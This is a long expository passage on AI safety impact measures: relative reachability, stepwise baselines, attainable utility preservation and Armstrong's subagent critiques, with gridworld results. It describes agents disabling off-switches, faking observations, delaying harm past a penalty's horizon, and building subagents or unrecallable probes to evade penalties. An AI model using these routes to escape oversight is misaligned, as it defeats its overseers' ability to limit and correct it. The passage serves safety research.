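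Each additional broken vase adds less to the penalty. In a room with many vases, breaking k of them leaves a fraction 2⁻ᵏ of the states reachable, so the undiscounted penalty is 1 − 2⁻ᵏ. Breaking the first vase adds 0.5, and breaking the tenth adds about 0.001. An agent that has already broken ten therefore has little reason to spare the eleventh, which is a milder form of the same problem.

### The stepwise inaction baseline

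Reachability can be combined with any baseline, and Krakovna and colleagues compared three. Using the starting state as the baseline gives the agent an incentive to interfere with other people. In their Sushi environment, a conveyor belt carries a dish to a person who will eat it. The starting state includes the dish, so the agent has a reason to take it off the belt before the person eats it. An inaction baseline removes this incentive, because the person also eats the dish if the agent does nothing.

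But an inaction baseline can lead the agent to undo its own work. Suppose it earns a reward for rescuing a vase that is about to fall off a conveyor belt. The vase would have broken if the agent had done nothing, so after collecting its reward the agent may put the vase back on the belt.

The stepwise inaction baseline is the state that would have resulted if the agent had acted as it did until the last step and then done nothing. Once the agent has rescued the vase, this baseline includes the intact vase, so the agent gains nothing by breaking it.

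On its own, this baseline misses delayed effects. A vase the agent has just put on a belt is still whole one step later, and by the time it falls, the baseline includes the fall. The measure therefore projects both states forward, assuming the agent does nothing more, and averages reachability along each path with weights (1 − γ)γᵏ for k steps ahead. With γ = 0.99, a loss that begins after two steps receives 98% of the full penalty, and one that begins after 100 steps receives 37%.

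Doing nothing is also a poor standard of comparison for an agent in the middle of a task. Krakovna and colleagues give the example of a car that would crash on a winding road if the agent driving it did nothing. The agent is not penalized for spilling coffee in the car, because the coffee would spill in the crash anyway.

By 2021, Krakovna had turned against the stepwise version because it gives the robot no reason to close the front door, as she explained on AXRP, a podcast about AI safety research. She was not satisfied with the alternative either, because a world in which the agent never acted becomes less relevant as time passes. The stepwise version does have an advantage for distant regions. The two worlds it compares share their history up to the last step, so chance events elsewhere have had little time to turn out differently.

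### A clock or a drifting star

Suppose the model of a household includes the time, and a robot moves a vase from a table to a shelf. At noon, the baseline state is "vase on the table, noon" and the actual state is "vase on the shelf, noon". The robot can put the vase back in one step, but by then it is a minute past noon. It can never reach the baseline state, so unreachability gives the move a penalty of 1, the same as for smashing the vase or burning down the house. The penalty is 0 only if the house matches the baseline exactly.

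A drifting star that never returns to the same position has the same effect if the model includes it. The star determines the penalty on all the agent's local actions, even if it is outside the agent's future light cone.

The problem arises because the clock never shows the same reading twice. If it showed only the hour and each step took an hour, the robot could restore the baseline state within 24 steps. The moved vase would then score 1 − 0.99²⁴, or about 0.21, while the smashed vase would still score 1.

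Relative reachability compares what the robot can reach from two states with the same clock reading. States with past readings are unreachable from both, so they don't add to the penalty. Suppose the model has 1,000 clock readings and two positions for the vase, which makes 2,000 states. Moving the vase makes only one more state unreachable, "vase on the table" at the present reading. The robot can still reach every later state as soon as it could have from the baseline, so the penalty is 1/2,000, or 0.0005.

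Now suppose instead that the vase is either intact or broken. If the robot smashes it at the start, it can no longer reach a state with an intact vase at any later reading. The penalty is about 0.5 without discounting and about 0.05 with γ_r = 0.99, which is still a hundred times the penalty for moving the vase.

The clock does distort relative reachability in another way, because the formula divides by all 2,000 states, including those in the past. If the robot smashes the vase with only 100 readings left, the undiscounted penalty is 0.05 instead of 0.5.

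DeepMind's own tests contain a clock of this kind. The belt in Sushi moves one square after every action, and Krakovna explained on AXRP that the agent can therefore never return to the starting state. When the starting state is the baseline, unreachability stays at its maximum whatever the agent does, so the agent has no reason to touch the dish. *Designing agent incentives to avoid side effects*, which summarises the tests, says the measure passes this one "arguably, for the wrong reason".

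### Twenty frozen bits

Suppose the model also contains m yes-or-no facts that never change and that the agent cannot alter, such as whether each of m distant stars has a planet. These are frozen bits. Each household state now comes in 2ᵐ versions, one for every possible setting of the bits. The agent can only ever reach versions with the actual setting, whether or not it breaks the vase, so all the others add zero to the sum. But the formula still includes them in |S|:

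d_RR with the frozen bits = d_RR without them / 2ᵐ

For m = 20, the divisor is 1,048,576. Breaking one of the two vases cost 0.5 before and now costs about 0.0000005.

Designers could multiply β by 2ᵐ to compensate, but this works only while the model stays the same. If the agent learns about ten more stars, its penalties shrink by a further factor of 1,024.

Unreachable coin tosses dilute Armstrong and Levinstein's penalty in much the same way, but remote facts don't if the agent is sure of them. Relative reachability averages over every state the model allows, however improbable, so its penalty shrinks even if the agent is certain which stars have planets. Plain unreachability doesn't average over states, and frozen bits leave it unchanged.

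### Repairs that need to know what is inaccessible

An obvious fix is to average only over the states that the agent could reach from the baseline, which restores the penalty of 0.5 for the broken vase. But the agent must then already know which states are inaccessible. Wrongly including some inaccessible states shrinks all its penalties together. Wrongly excluding the cellar is more serious, because the agent can then flood it without penalty.

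In the 2018 experiments, Krakovna and colleagues instead estimated reachability from the agent's experience. They initially set it to zero between any two different states and raised it only when the agent's own moves revealed a route. An average over the states the agent has visited would leave out other arrangements of the stars, but it would also leave out a cellar the agent has never entered, because experience alone does not show whether the agent can't reach a place or hasn't tried.

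Designers could also give each state its own weight. Krakovna and colleagues suggest learning the weights from human feedback, since people value access to some states much more than others. In *Tradeoff between desirable properties for baseline choices in impact measures*, Krakovna, writing as Vika (2020), thought it plausible that an agent could learn what it needs by observing the world, without explicit human input. A weight of zero on every state with the wrong stars would solve the problem, but human feedback or observation would have to show that the stars are out of reach.

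On the AXRP podcast, Krakovna favoured describing the world as coarsely as possible while keeping the distinctions that matter to people. Such a description leaves out the positions of air molecules, which no robot could restore. It can still include facts that no agent can change, such as whether a distant planet has life on it, because people may care about them.

For large models, Krakovna and colleagues also define a version that gives partial credit for reaching a similar state. The credit is e^(−δ), where δ is the distance between the state the agent reaches and the target. If each frozen bit that differs from the target adds c to δ, the penalty is multiplied by ((1 + e^(−c))/2)ᵐ. With 20 frozen bits, this is about 0.0005 for c = 1 and 0.38 for c = 0.1, compared with 0.000001 for the original measure. But if the same small c applied to the vase, a broken vase would count as nearly the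 same as a whole one. Designers would want a large c for the vase and a small one for the stars, so they would again have to know which parts of the state describe the vase and which describe the stars.

Splitting the state into factors reduces the dilution without labelling each star. The agent could measure reachability separately for the vase and for each frozen bit, then average the 21 results. The penalty for breaking the vase would then be 0.5/21, or about 0.024. Adding the results instead of averaging them would restore the full 0.5. The dilution would return within any factor that mixed accessible and inaccessible things, so designers must still keep them in separate factors.

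Measuring each factor separately also misses lost combinations. Suppose the agent damages a fuse so that either of two lamps can be on, but not both at once. Each lamp can still be on or off, so neither factor shows a loss.

### Discounting limits range in steps, not metres

If γ_r is below 1, a state N steps from the baseline can add at most γ_rᴺ to the sum. When γ_r is 0.99, this maximum is about 0.5 at 69 steps and about 0.00004 at 1,000. Discounting therefore sets a soft limit on range, so designers don't have to draw a boundary in space.

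The number of steps may have little to do with physical distance. A household robot with an internet connection could be one step from opening a valve in Sydney and 200 steps from reaching the attic, which would get a weight of 0.13. The range also depends on how often the agent acts. If engineers make the robot act ten times a second instead of once, the attic is 2,000 steps away, and they would have to raise γ_r to about 0.999 to keep the same range.

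This limit applies to what the agent could go on to do, and it does not make the penalty for distant damage small. Suppose the agent sends a command that smashes a vase on the other side of the planet. If the model includes that vase, the agent can no longer reach any state in which the vase is whole, including states in which the agent never leaves home. A remote change that would take 1,000 steps to reverse counts as almost irreversible, because the reachability of the state the agent has just left falls from 1 to 0.00004.

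In the comments on Vika's post, Alexander Turner wrote that vases broken on the other side of the planet would never show up in an attainable utility penalty. Attainable utility scores a chosen set of goals, so it would miss the loss if those goals concern only the agent's surroundings. A measure over complete states registers the loss if the model includes the vases.

Distant states can also matter when there are many of them. Fifteen yes-or-no features that the agent could change only after a 1,000-step journey have 32,768 combinations. Each combination counts for only about 0.00004, but together they count for about 1.4, more than a single state next to the agent.

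### Whose access the measure protects

Reachability depends on what one agent can do. Suppose the robot locks a storeroom and keeps the only key. It can still reach every state almost as quickly as before, so its penalty is close to zero, even though the family can no longer get into the room. Naiff and Goel call such measures indexical because they are defined by the particular agent's abilities.

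Relative reachability also places no limit on new access, because it counts only losses. An agent could build a spacecraft that brings another star system within its reach and receive no penalty for the added reach. Krakovna and colleagues also test a version that takes the absolute difference, so that gains count too. They warn that this version can keep the agent from making changes that people want.

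### What the first experiments found

The 2018 tests took place in gridworlds, small simulated rooms made of squares. Krakovna and colleagues call them simplistic and offer the results as a proof of concept. The Sushi gridworld tests for interference, and Vase tests whether an agent puts a rescued vase back on its belt. In Box, a box blocks the way to the goal. On the shortest route, the agent pushes the box permanently into a corner, while a slightly longer route leaves it movable. The agent can't restore the starting state after either route, because it ends up on the other side of the box.

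The agents learned by trial and error over 10,000 episodes, and the researchers averaged the results over 20 runs with different random seeds. They scaled performance so that 1 meant the desired behaviour and 0 the undesired one. With no penalty, the agent scored 0.8 in Sushi, 0.98 in Vase and 0 in Box. The table lists the baselines with which each measure failed. For relative reachability, it uses the version that counts only losses.

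| Measure | Failures in Sushi | Failures in Vase | Failures in Box |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unreachability, discounted | none | inaction | all three |
| Unreachability, undiscounted | none | none | all three |
| Relative reachability, discounted | starting state | inaction | none |
| Relative reachability, undiscounted | starting state | none | none |

With the stepwise baseline, relative reachability and attainable utility both passed all three tests. Undiscounted relative reachability also passed with the ordinary inaction baseline. Taking the vase off the belt is reversible, so without discounting it carries no penalty and the agent has nothing to undo.

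A fourth environment gave the agent a way to disable its off switch. With the inaction baseline, the agent disabled the switch when relative reachability counted only losses, but not when it counted gains as well. The researchers had no results for the stepwise baseline there because their implementation assumed a deterministic world.

The test conditions favoured the penalties. For each penalty in each environment, the researchers tried eight values of β from 0.1 to 300 and kept the one that scored best on the behaviour they wanted. The agent never saw that score, but designers of a real system would not have one to use for choosing β. The agent also had a perfect model of what would happen if it did nothing. The results show that a suitable β exists in small environments, but not how to find one elsewhere.

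The method also computes reachability between every pair of states, which is impractical beyond gridworlds. Including every setting of 20 frozen bits in the table would multiply the number of pairs by 2⁴⁰, or about a trillion.

### The future-tasks method

*Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2020) derived a similar measure from the idea that side effects matter because they can interfere with later tasks. For example, a broken vase matters because somebody may later want to put flowers in it. The agent therefore earns an auxiliary reward based on how quickly it could complete a possible future task, starting from the state in which its current task ends. The future task is to reach a goal state drawn at random, with every state equally likely.

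By itself, this reward encourages interference, since a dish that somebody has eaten is no use for future tasks. Krakovna and colleagues say that an agent has an incentive to interfere if, when it has no current task, some other policy would earn more auxiliary reward than the baseline policy, such as doing nothing. Their example is a world with two states, in which the baseline policy moves the agent from the first state to the second and the agent can never return. Staying in the first state keeps both goals available. With a discount factor of 0.99, the agent prefers to stay unless the second goal is at least 100 times as likely as the first.

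Their solution adds an imaginary reference agent that has followed the baseline policy from the start. Both agents set out for the new goal, and the real agent earns its reward only once both have arrived. In a deterministic world where they need n and n′ steps, the reward for that goal is

γ^max(n, n′) = γ^n′ − max(γ^n′ − γⁿ, 0)

The last term, averaged over all goals, is relative reachability. The term before it depends only on the reference agent, so the real agent cannot change it. Maximising this reward therefore amounts to minimising relative reachability, and Krakovna and colleagues prove that, in a deterministic world, the reward creates no motive to interfere.

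The agreement holds only if the goals are equally likely and the baseline runs from the start. With a stepwise baseline, the agent's earlier actions affect the reference agent's position. The agent could then take the sushi off the belt so that later baselines include the sushi, and it would again have a motive to interfere.

Inaccessible goals have the same effect here as before. If a goal requires a star to have a planet that it lacks, neither agent can reach the goal, so the reward is zero whatever the real agent does. But such goals still make up nearly all of a uniform sample. The experiments estimated the reward from ten sampled goals. With 20 frozen bits, the chance that at least one of ten uniformly sampled goals matches the actual stars is about 1 in 100,000. One version of the agent sampled goals from states it had already encountered, which avoids this problem but again leaves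 out places it has never visited.

The 2020 tests used Sushi, Box, a simpler vase room and two puzzles called Soko-coin. In Soko-coin, the agent collects two or three coins in a room with the same number of boxes. Collecting a coin is irreversible, and the agent can save time by pushing boxes into places where they get stuck. The table gives the average number of interferences per episode in Sushi and of side effects in the other rooms.

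| Auxiliary reward | Sushi | Vase | Box | Two coins | Three coins |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Ability to return to the start | 0 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Future tasks, no baseline | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | no result |
| Future tasks with baseline | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | no result |
| Future tasks with baseline, neural network | 0.05 | 0.12 | 0.22 | 0.53 | 1.04 |

The exact method ran out of memory in the room with three coins. Estimating the auxiliary reward with a small neural network was feasible in that room, but the agent still caused about one side effect per episode, a third as many as an agent with no auxiliary reward.

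The proof does not extend to worlds with chance events. Krakovna and colleagues describe a person who walks into the room and knocks over a vase 10% of the time. The agent should let the person break the vase in those cases and should not break it in the others. If the agent simulates the reference world separately, with its own random events, and does nothing, the vase survives in both worlds with probability 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81. If it blocks the person's way, that probability rises to 0.9, so the agent gets more reward by interfering.

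The motive disappears if the same chance events occur in both worlds, because the vase then survives in both with probability 0.9. Regions the agent cannot affect also cancel out under this condition. A programmer can meet the condition in a simulation by fixing the random seed, the number that determines every chance event. On AXRP, Krakovna said it was unclear how to do this in the real world.

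## Measuring what the agent could still achieve (2018 to 2020)

Relative reachability has trouble with clocks and stars because it averages over a list of complete world states. Alexander Turner, then a graduate student at Oregon State University, proposed a measure that doesn't need such a list. In his view, an event has an impact on someone if it changes how well they can get what they want. His penalty therefore compares how well the agent could pursue various goals after an action with how well it could pursue them after doing nothing.

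A distant region then counts only if it affects one of those goals within the period the calculation covers. Turner regards this as an advantage, because rearranging stars that nobody can reach would change the state of the universe enormously without interfering with anyone's plans. But harm to people far away may also leave an agent's own abilities unchanged.

### Impact on whom?

In the 2019 post *World State is the Wrong Abstraction for Impact*, Turner prefers to ask why people think some events are a big deal. He argues that he and others had started from the wrong question by asking which things are impactful, and had then replaced it with the easier question of how much two world states differ. Losing your keys or failing an important exam changes the physical world very little, but it can be a big deal to you.

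One of Turner's test cases is a distant planet called Iniron, where people on Earth learn that someone is torturing humans. Turner asks how this looks to a human and to a Pebblehoarder, an imaginary robot that values only collections of pebbles. The human wants to help, but the Pebblehoarder does not care because no pebbles are at stake.

An asteroid hitting Earth is bad for every agent there, whatever its goals. Even a Pebblehoarder on Earth would lose the ability to collect pebbles if the asteroid killed it. Turner calls this objective impact, in contrast to value impact, which depends on what an agent cares about. Objective impact still depends on where an agent is, so Pebblehoarders on their home planet lose nothing when the asteroid hits Earth. Similarly, someone who finds $100 can pursue almost any goal a little better, but the rest of the universe is no better off.

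The torture on Iniron is therefore an objective impact on its victims and a value impact on the people on Earth who care about them. Distance delays the value impact but does not weaken it. People judge what they can achieve by what they know, so if Iniron is 100 light years away, the impact on Earth comes a century after the torture begins. By this definition, nothing would ever have an impact on an agent that had foreseen everything, because it would never revise its estimates.

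A commenter on the post used the same idea to define access. If a pile of money lies fifty steps away, it matters little whether it is in front of you or behind you, because you can reach it either way. If the money is on the Moon, you can't reach it, so moving it to Alpha Centauri would change nothing for you. This coarse-grains the world by what a person can get hold of. The grouping depends on how far ahead the person looks, since someone who expected to have a rocket in ten years would much rather the money stayed on the Moon.

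### Attainable utility preservation

Turner proposed his measure in *Towards a New Impact Measure* (2018). Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency via Attainable Utility Preservation*, put it in a simpler form. Designers give the agent a set of auxiliary rewards, which are goals it does not pursue but uses to test whether its abilities have changed. Q_i(s, a) is the total discounted reward the agent could expect on auxiliary goal i if it took action a in state s and then pursued that goal as well as possible. The symbol ∅ stands for doing nothing for one step. The formulas are

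Penalty(s, a) = Σ |Q_i(s, a) − Q_i(s, ∅)|

Scale(s) = Σ Q_i(s, ∅)

r_AUP(s, a) = r(s, a) − λ · Penalty(s, a) / Scale(s)

Here r is the task reward and λ sets the weight of the penalty. The baseline is stepwise because the agent compares acting now with doing nothing now. Suppose two auxiliary goals are each worth 10 if the agent does nothing, and an action changes these values to 8 and 11. The penalty is 2 + 1 = 3 and the scale is 20, so with λ = 0.67 the agent loses about 0.1 from its task reward.

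The penalty counts gains in ability as well as losses. Turner and colleagues explain this with an agent that expects people to shut it down. Once it is off, it can't achieve anything, so avoiding shutdown increases its ability to achieve nearly every auxiliary goal compared with doing nothing. If the penalty covered only losses, the agent could hide to avoid shutdown without being penalized.

Relative reachability is a special case of this approach, with one auxiliary goal for each state. Frozen bits, which the agent can't change, dilute the relative reachability penalty, but they don't dilute a penalty based on random auxiliary rewards. Suppose that each reward assigns a random number to every complete state, and that each state includes 20 frozen bits. Only states with the actual values of those bits can occur, and across those states the reward is a random function of the household. The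 typical penalty therefore stays the same size, whereas the relative reachability penalty shrinks by a factor of about a million.

Unpredictable distant events do weaken random rewards. If a star takes one of 10,000 equally likely positions at every step, the agent's expected reward for any arrangement of the house is an average over those positions, so the differences between arrangements shrink about a hundredfold.

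Dividing the penalty by the scale can also bring back dilution. Suppose designers write 30 auxiliary rewards about the house and 270 about stars that the agent can't affect, all with similar values. The star rewards add nothing to the penalty but make the scale ten times larger, so every penalty falls to a tenth. Turner and colleagues also allow designers to use the penalty for some mild action as the scale, such as making a single paperclip, which Turner suggested in 2018. The star rewards then add nothing to the penalty or the scale.

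### A colony ten light years away

A region can affect the penalty only if an auxiliary reward depends on it. Its effect also depends on whether the reward is defined on the state of the world or on what the agent observes, and on how far ahead the agent looks. Turner's 2018 version defines goals on the agent's record of actions and observations, while the 2019 version defines rewards on states.

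Suppose an agent on Earth can send a signal that would permanently harm a colony ten light years away. One auxiliary reward gives 1 for each year the colony is unharmed. Another gives 1 for each year the agent's telescope shows an unharmed colony. The agent discounts future rewards by a factor of 0.9 per year.

| Reward depends on | Years until the signal affects it | Weight of that year | Value if the agent does nothing | Value if it sends the signal |
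|---|---|---|---|---|
| The colony's state | 10 | 0.35 | 10 | 6.5 |
| The agent's observations | 20 | 0.12 | 10 | 8.8 |

The second reward takes twice as long to change because light from the damaged colony has to travel back. Since the harm is permanent, the share of value lost equals the weight of the first affected year, which is 35% for the first reward and 12% for the second. If the agent looks only five years ahead, each reward is worth about 4.1 whether or not it sends the signal, so the penalty is zero.

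Even with an unlimited horizon, the penalty may be small. If the colony appears in only one of 30 auxiliary rewards, each worth 10, and the signal affects none of the others, the scaled penalty is 3.5/300, or about 0.012. With λ = 0.67, the agent would harm the colony to gain an extra 0.01 on a task worth 1.

The penalty can be larger for helping the colony than for harming it. Suppose the colony will die out in ten years unless a signal leaves Earth this year. Sending the signal raises the value of the state-based reward from 6.5 to 10. The change is 3.5, as in the attack, but the agent now divides it by 6.5 instead of 10. With this as the only auxiliary reward, the scaled penalty is 0.54 for the rescue and 0.35 for the attack. If the agent could still save the colony by acting next year, sending the signal now would carry almost no penalty, because doing nothing for one step would leave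 the same options open.

For a given horizon, rewards on states cover twice the distance that rewards on observations do, and so eight times the volume. The difference remains even with an infinite horizon. By Ord's figures, an agent can affect galaxies up to 16.5 billion light years away but can receive a signal back only from those within 8.2 billion. Rewards on observations could therefore depend on what happens in only about 12% of the volume the agent can affect.

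Observations are also easier to fake. Turner lists "observational wireheading" among the tactics that could defeat his 2018 measure, in which the agent builds a device that detects which goal it is pursuing and displays whatever observations keep its attainable utilities unchanged. An agent that had harmed the colony could put a picture of a thriving colony in front of its telescope.

Turner also lists the tactic of delaying an impact until the calculation no longer covers it. An agent that signals a distant region gets this delay without planning it, because the signal is still travelling when a five-year horizon ends. Turner suggested penalising any action that does not improve the agent's prospects on its main task compared with doing nothing. This would block a signal whose only purpose was to cause harm later, but not one that also helped with the task.

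An early test showed how an agent might exploit such a limit. In a small simulated room, the agent had to cross the path of a dog without running it over. The penalty was calculated as if the agent might stop after any step, and stopping in the dog's path would be harmful. The agent waited to cross until its plan was nearly over, when the penalty no longer included the effects of stopping there.

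### The agent's abilities as a proxy for ours

Turner's account of impact concerns what people can achieve, but his formula measures what the agent can achieve. In 2018 he acknowledged that one might want to measure people's attainable utilities directly, but he thought this would be complicated and that using the agent's as a proxy led to better behaviour.

A commenter on the 2019 post pointed out that an AI needs a detailed understanding of human values to know whether an action affects what people can achieve. If designers could give it that understanding, it was unclear what the penalty would add. Another commenter replied that slightly wrong auxiliary goals might do little damage even where a slightly wrong main goal would be catastrophic, so an impact measure might need less knowledge of human values than a full solution would.

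Turner answered that the approach he favoured would not need to learn human values. He conjectured that agents with the wrong goals cause catastrophes mainly because they gain power, meaning the ability to achieve a wide range of goals. An agent that does not gain power over people leaves them able to pursue their own goals, even if it has not learned what those goals are.

The proxy also relies on different goals requiring many of the same things. Turner and colleagues give the example of a factory robot that breaks expensive equipment. The equipment could have made many kinds of widget, so the damage interferes with many goals, probably including the one the robot's designers should have specified. An agent that protects its ability to pursue a varied set of goals would therefore tend to protect things that people need.

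### Tests in five small rooms

Turner and colleagues tested this idea in five gridworlds. Three resembled DeepMind's tests. Options had a crate that could get stuck in a corner, Offset had the rescued vase and its conveyor belt, and Correction shut the agent down after two steps unless it disabled an off-switch. In Damage, a person paced across the agent's path. In Interference, a pallet was moving towards a person, and the agent was supposed to leave the pallet alone.

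The agent earned a reward of 1 for completing the task. If it caused the side effect, the researchers subtracted 2 from its performance score, which the agent never saw. For each trial, they generated 30 auxiliary rewards, each assigning every state a random value between 0 and 1. They set the discount factor to 0.996 and λ to 0.67.

One version of the agent learned by trial and error, without a model of the room. It explored at random for 4,000 episodes, then mostly followed what it had learned for another 2,000. The researchers averaged its performance over 50 trials. The other penalised agents had a perfect model and planned nine steps ahead.

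| Agent | Rooms in which it failed |
|---|---|
| No penalty | Options, Damage, Correction |
| Attainable utility, with planning | none |
| Attainable utility, without a model | Correction |
| Attainable utility, counting only losses | Correction |
| Attainable utility, inaction baseline | Offset |
| Attainable utility, starting-state baseline | Correction, Interference |
| Relative reachability | Correction, Offset |

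The agent without a model failed Correction because its penalty covered effects only one step ahead. If the only auxiliary reward is 1 for every step the agent stays on, disabling the switch at once gives a discounted total of 1/(1 − 0.996) = 250. Doing nothing for one step gives 249, because the agent could still disable the switch on the next step. The penalty is therefore based on a difference of only 1, although the agent is choosing between staying on and shutting down. The full planning version avoided this mistake by comparing outcomes after several more steps of doing nothing. The version with a starting-state baseline did not avoid it, because it compared the agent's prospects with those at the start, before any shutdown.

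The researchers also varied the number of auxiliary rewards in Options and found that five random ones were enough to prevent the side effect. They took this as evidence that an agent's prospects on different goals rise and fall together. If those prospects were unrelated, the agent would probably need an enormous number of random rewards before one happened to protect the crate.

These early results are weaker evidence for attainable utility itself than the table may suggest, because Turner and colleagues expected relative reachability to pass all five tests too if it used a stepwise baseline and counted gains. Turner's 2022 thesis, *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence*, describes similar behaviour in SafeLife, a larger set of environments based on Conway's Game of Life. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) replaces the auxiliary values with arbitrary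 scoring functions and adjusts λ while the agent runs, to limit how often bad outcomes occur.

### Testing the proxy on the colony

The gridworlds suited the proxy because the agent shared a small room with everything it might damage. The random rewards covered the complete state of that room, including the crate and the person. A real-world robot would have far less complete information about its surroundings. Turner and colleagues speculated that a small sample of rewards related to the robot's work would be enough to make it careful.

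For the agent on Earth, such rewards might concern cleaning floors, stacking pallets and making paperclips. If the colony sends no goods or information to Earth, destroying it doesn't change how well the agent could do at any of these tasks, so the penalty is zero even though the colonists lose everything. Turner's asteroid example leads to the same conclusion, since an objective impact affects the agents who are there, and the colony's destruction affects the paperclip agent no more than the asteroid affects a Pebblehoarder on its home planet.

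The penalty on gaining power offers some protection. If harming the colony required a giant transmitter, building one would probably help the agent achieve many other goals, and so incur a penalty. But the penalty would not stop an agent that already had access to a suitable transmitter and only needed to send a short message.

Turner also expected the threat of shutdown to make agents careful. If people would switch the agent off when they learned what it had done, harming the colony would threaten all of the agent's auxiliary goals. He added that an agent might still do small bad things if it was practically certain that people would not find out. Light from the damaged colony would arrive only after 20 years, so until then people could find out only from the message in the transmitter's records.

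Rewards on the state of the whole world would cover the colony if the agent's model included it and the agent's horizon was long enough. The horizon would have to be far longer than in the experiments. If the agent takes one step per second, a discount factor of 0.996 gives anything it does at the distance of the Sun a weight of about 0.14, and anything it does one light year away a weight of practically zero.

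Designers could instead write an auxiliary reward for the colony's welfare, but they would have to decide in advance which distant places matter. On AXRP, Krakovna said that an impact measure probably can't be both useful and independent of human values, a point she credited to the AI safety researcher Rohin Shah. The colony example supports this point, because the agent's abilities give it no reason to treat an inhabited planet differently from a bare rock at the same distance.

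A very powerful agent raises the same problem even in nearby regions. Turner applied Arbital's Omni Test to his measure. An agent with perfect control over every particle could undo anything it did, so none of its actions would change what it could achieve. His 2018 version handles this case with a special rule that the agent must do nothing if the small reference action has no measurable impact. He called this result trivial and not representative of how agents would usually behave. Without the rule, the agent could take a city apart without penalty, regardless of what happened to the residents, because it could always put the city back.

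### Building a subagent

Measuring the agent's own abilities leaves another gap, since the agent can have something else act on its behalf. In 2018 Turner argued that creating a powerful successor would be about as impactful as being one. Armstrong disputed this in 2020. In *Appendix: how a subagent could get powerful*, he describes a robot, A, that must reach a blue button at the end of a long corridor. Alcoves along the corridor contain teleporters, and any robot that enters one can teleport anywhere from then on. To prevent this, the designers add an auxiliary reward for standing on a red button that A can reach only by teleporting.

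If A is two moves from a teleporter, it could be on the red button in three turns. With a discount factor of 0.9 and a reward of 1, that is worth 0.9³, or about 0.73. Moving one step closer raises this value to 0.81, so A incurs a penalty. So far, the measure works as intended, because a heavy enough penalty makes A zigzag along the corridor and always stay two moves from the nearest teleporter.

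Now suppose A can build a second robot, a subagent, from nearby parts. While building it, A stays two moves from the teleporter and its own quickest route to the red button does not change, so there is no penalty. Once the subagent is running, A does nothing forever. A stepwise baseline compares each of A's actions with doing nothing, so the penalty is then always zero. The subagent walks to the teleporter, gains the power the designers wanted to rule out, and presses the blue button.

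In *Subagents and impact measures, full and fully illustrated*, Armstrong explains how A could switch on the subagent without the penalty this might be expected to incur. A programs the subagent to do nothing for its first two turns and then do as it pleases. When A calculates what it could achieve on the auxiliary goal, it assumes that it would set off for the red button immediately, so the subagent would not get in its way. A never actually sets off, and after two turns the subagent can act freely.

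An ordinary inaction baseline restricts the subagent more, because it always compares against a world where A never built the subagent. But the penalty now only prevents the red button from being pressed, rather than preventing A from becoming able to press it. The subagent may learn to teleport as long as it leaves the button alone. Armstrong writes that attainable utility becomes, roughly, "twenty billion questions", a penalty on changes to a list of variables like the one he had proposed in 2012.

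Penalties on lost abilities are more robust. If A gives the subagent its only pair of legs, A itself can no longer reach the button, so it incurs a penalty unless the subagent still obeys A's orders. Armstrong therefore concludes that subagents undermine attainable utility, which is meant to limit power, much more than relative reachability, which is meant to keep states within reach.

Even without a second robot, the agent can reduce the penalty by restricting its own future actions, because the penalty is based on what it could do later. A robot that disables its ability to turn while walking can go straight past a forbidden square, because it could no longer turn into the square. In Armstrong's extreme case, A is shut in a box inside a powerful subagent that has promised to obey A in circumstances that will never arise.

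### Why distance helps the subagent

A subagent working beside A needs careful programming because almost anything it does might help or hinder A, but a subagent at another star needs far less. If A looks five years ahead, nothing the subagent does more than five light years away can change a state-based reward within that period. For observation-based rewards, the limit is two and a half light years.

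Discounting without a fixed horizon gives a similar result. A probe travelling at a tenth of light speed takes 42.5 years to reach Proxima Centauri. With a discount factor of 0.9 per year, whatever it does on arrival has a weight of about 0.011 in a reward defined on states. News of it reaches Earth more than four years later, when the weight is about 0.007. If the probe took over the whole system, the penalty would be around 1% of the penalty for an immediate takeover.

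The penalty also affects what kind of probe A would build. A probe that obeyed A would extend A's abilities, which the formula penalises, so A could avoid that penalty by building a probe that ignored all further orders. If using another star's resources would serve A's goal, A would therefore have a reason to send a probe that nobody, including A, could call back.

A measure that compares the world itself avoids this weakness if it uses an ordinary inaction baseline. As Armstrong notes in *Stepwise inaction and non-indexical impact measures*, such a measure counts a change the same whether the agent or a subagent causes it. If its variables included conditions at Proxima, and the agent could foresee what its probe would do there, the measure would count the takeover in full. Designers would then face the earlier problems of choosing the variables and deciding how much each distant place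 should count.

### Replies to the subagent argument

A commenter on *Stepwise inaction and non-indexical impact measures* thought the problem was smaller than Armstrong believed. In the example, the auxiliary reward applies only when A itself presses the red button, and the subagent never goes to the button. Designers could choose rewards that a subagent would inevitably affect, such as a reward for any state other than the one that existed before A built it. If A compared the outcomes after several steps of doing nothing, it would receive this reward in the world with the subagent but not in the world without it.

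That works in a room where nothing else moves. If the model includes a clock or a drifting star, the world leaves its starting state within one step whether or not A builds anything, so the reward no longer distinguishes the two cases. Designers would have to define the reward on a part of the world that stays unchanged without the subagent, which is hard to find on a planet where so much else is changing.

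Armstrong replied that a penalty for building the subagent is not enough, because it has to be larger than the penalty for any other useful plan. Designers will set the penalty's weight low enough for the agent to do something. A subagent can control the auxiliary values much more precisely than A could by ordinary work, so building one might still be the useful plan with the lowest penalty.

Commenting on Armstrong's first example, Turner called the gap between an agent's measured power and its actual power the main open challenge in impact measurement. Later in February 2020, he proposed replacing the agent's auxiliary rewards with its own task reward and penalising only increases in the agent's ability to earn that reward. He reasoned that an agent seeks power to do better at its task, so a subagent that limited this ability would defeat its own purpose. He reported one encouraging test,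 in Correction, where the earlier model-free agent disabled its off-switch whenever λ was 1 or less, while the new version did so only when λ was 0.125 or less.

Armstrong described a way around this version too, although Turner credits someone called Ofer with noticing it first. Suppose A can finish building a subagent this turn, or pause and finish it next turn. A programs the subagent to hold A back for one turn if A finishes it this turn, but not if A finishes it next turn. Either way, A loses one turn, so its expected task reward is the same whether it builds or pauses, and building adds no penalty. Once the subagent exists, A can again do nothing forever. Turner basically agreed that the underlying problem was an agent's freedom to restrict its own future actions, but he expected a better design to solve it.

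The revision also removes whatever protection the auxiliary rewards gave distant places. A paperclip maker's task reward does not depend on the colony, and destroying the colony would not help it make more paperclips later. Its penalty for sending the signal would therefore be zero, regardless of the distance or time horizon.

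## Partial views and learned world models (2019 to 2026)

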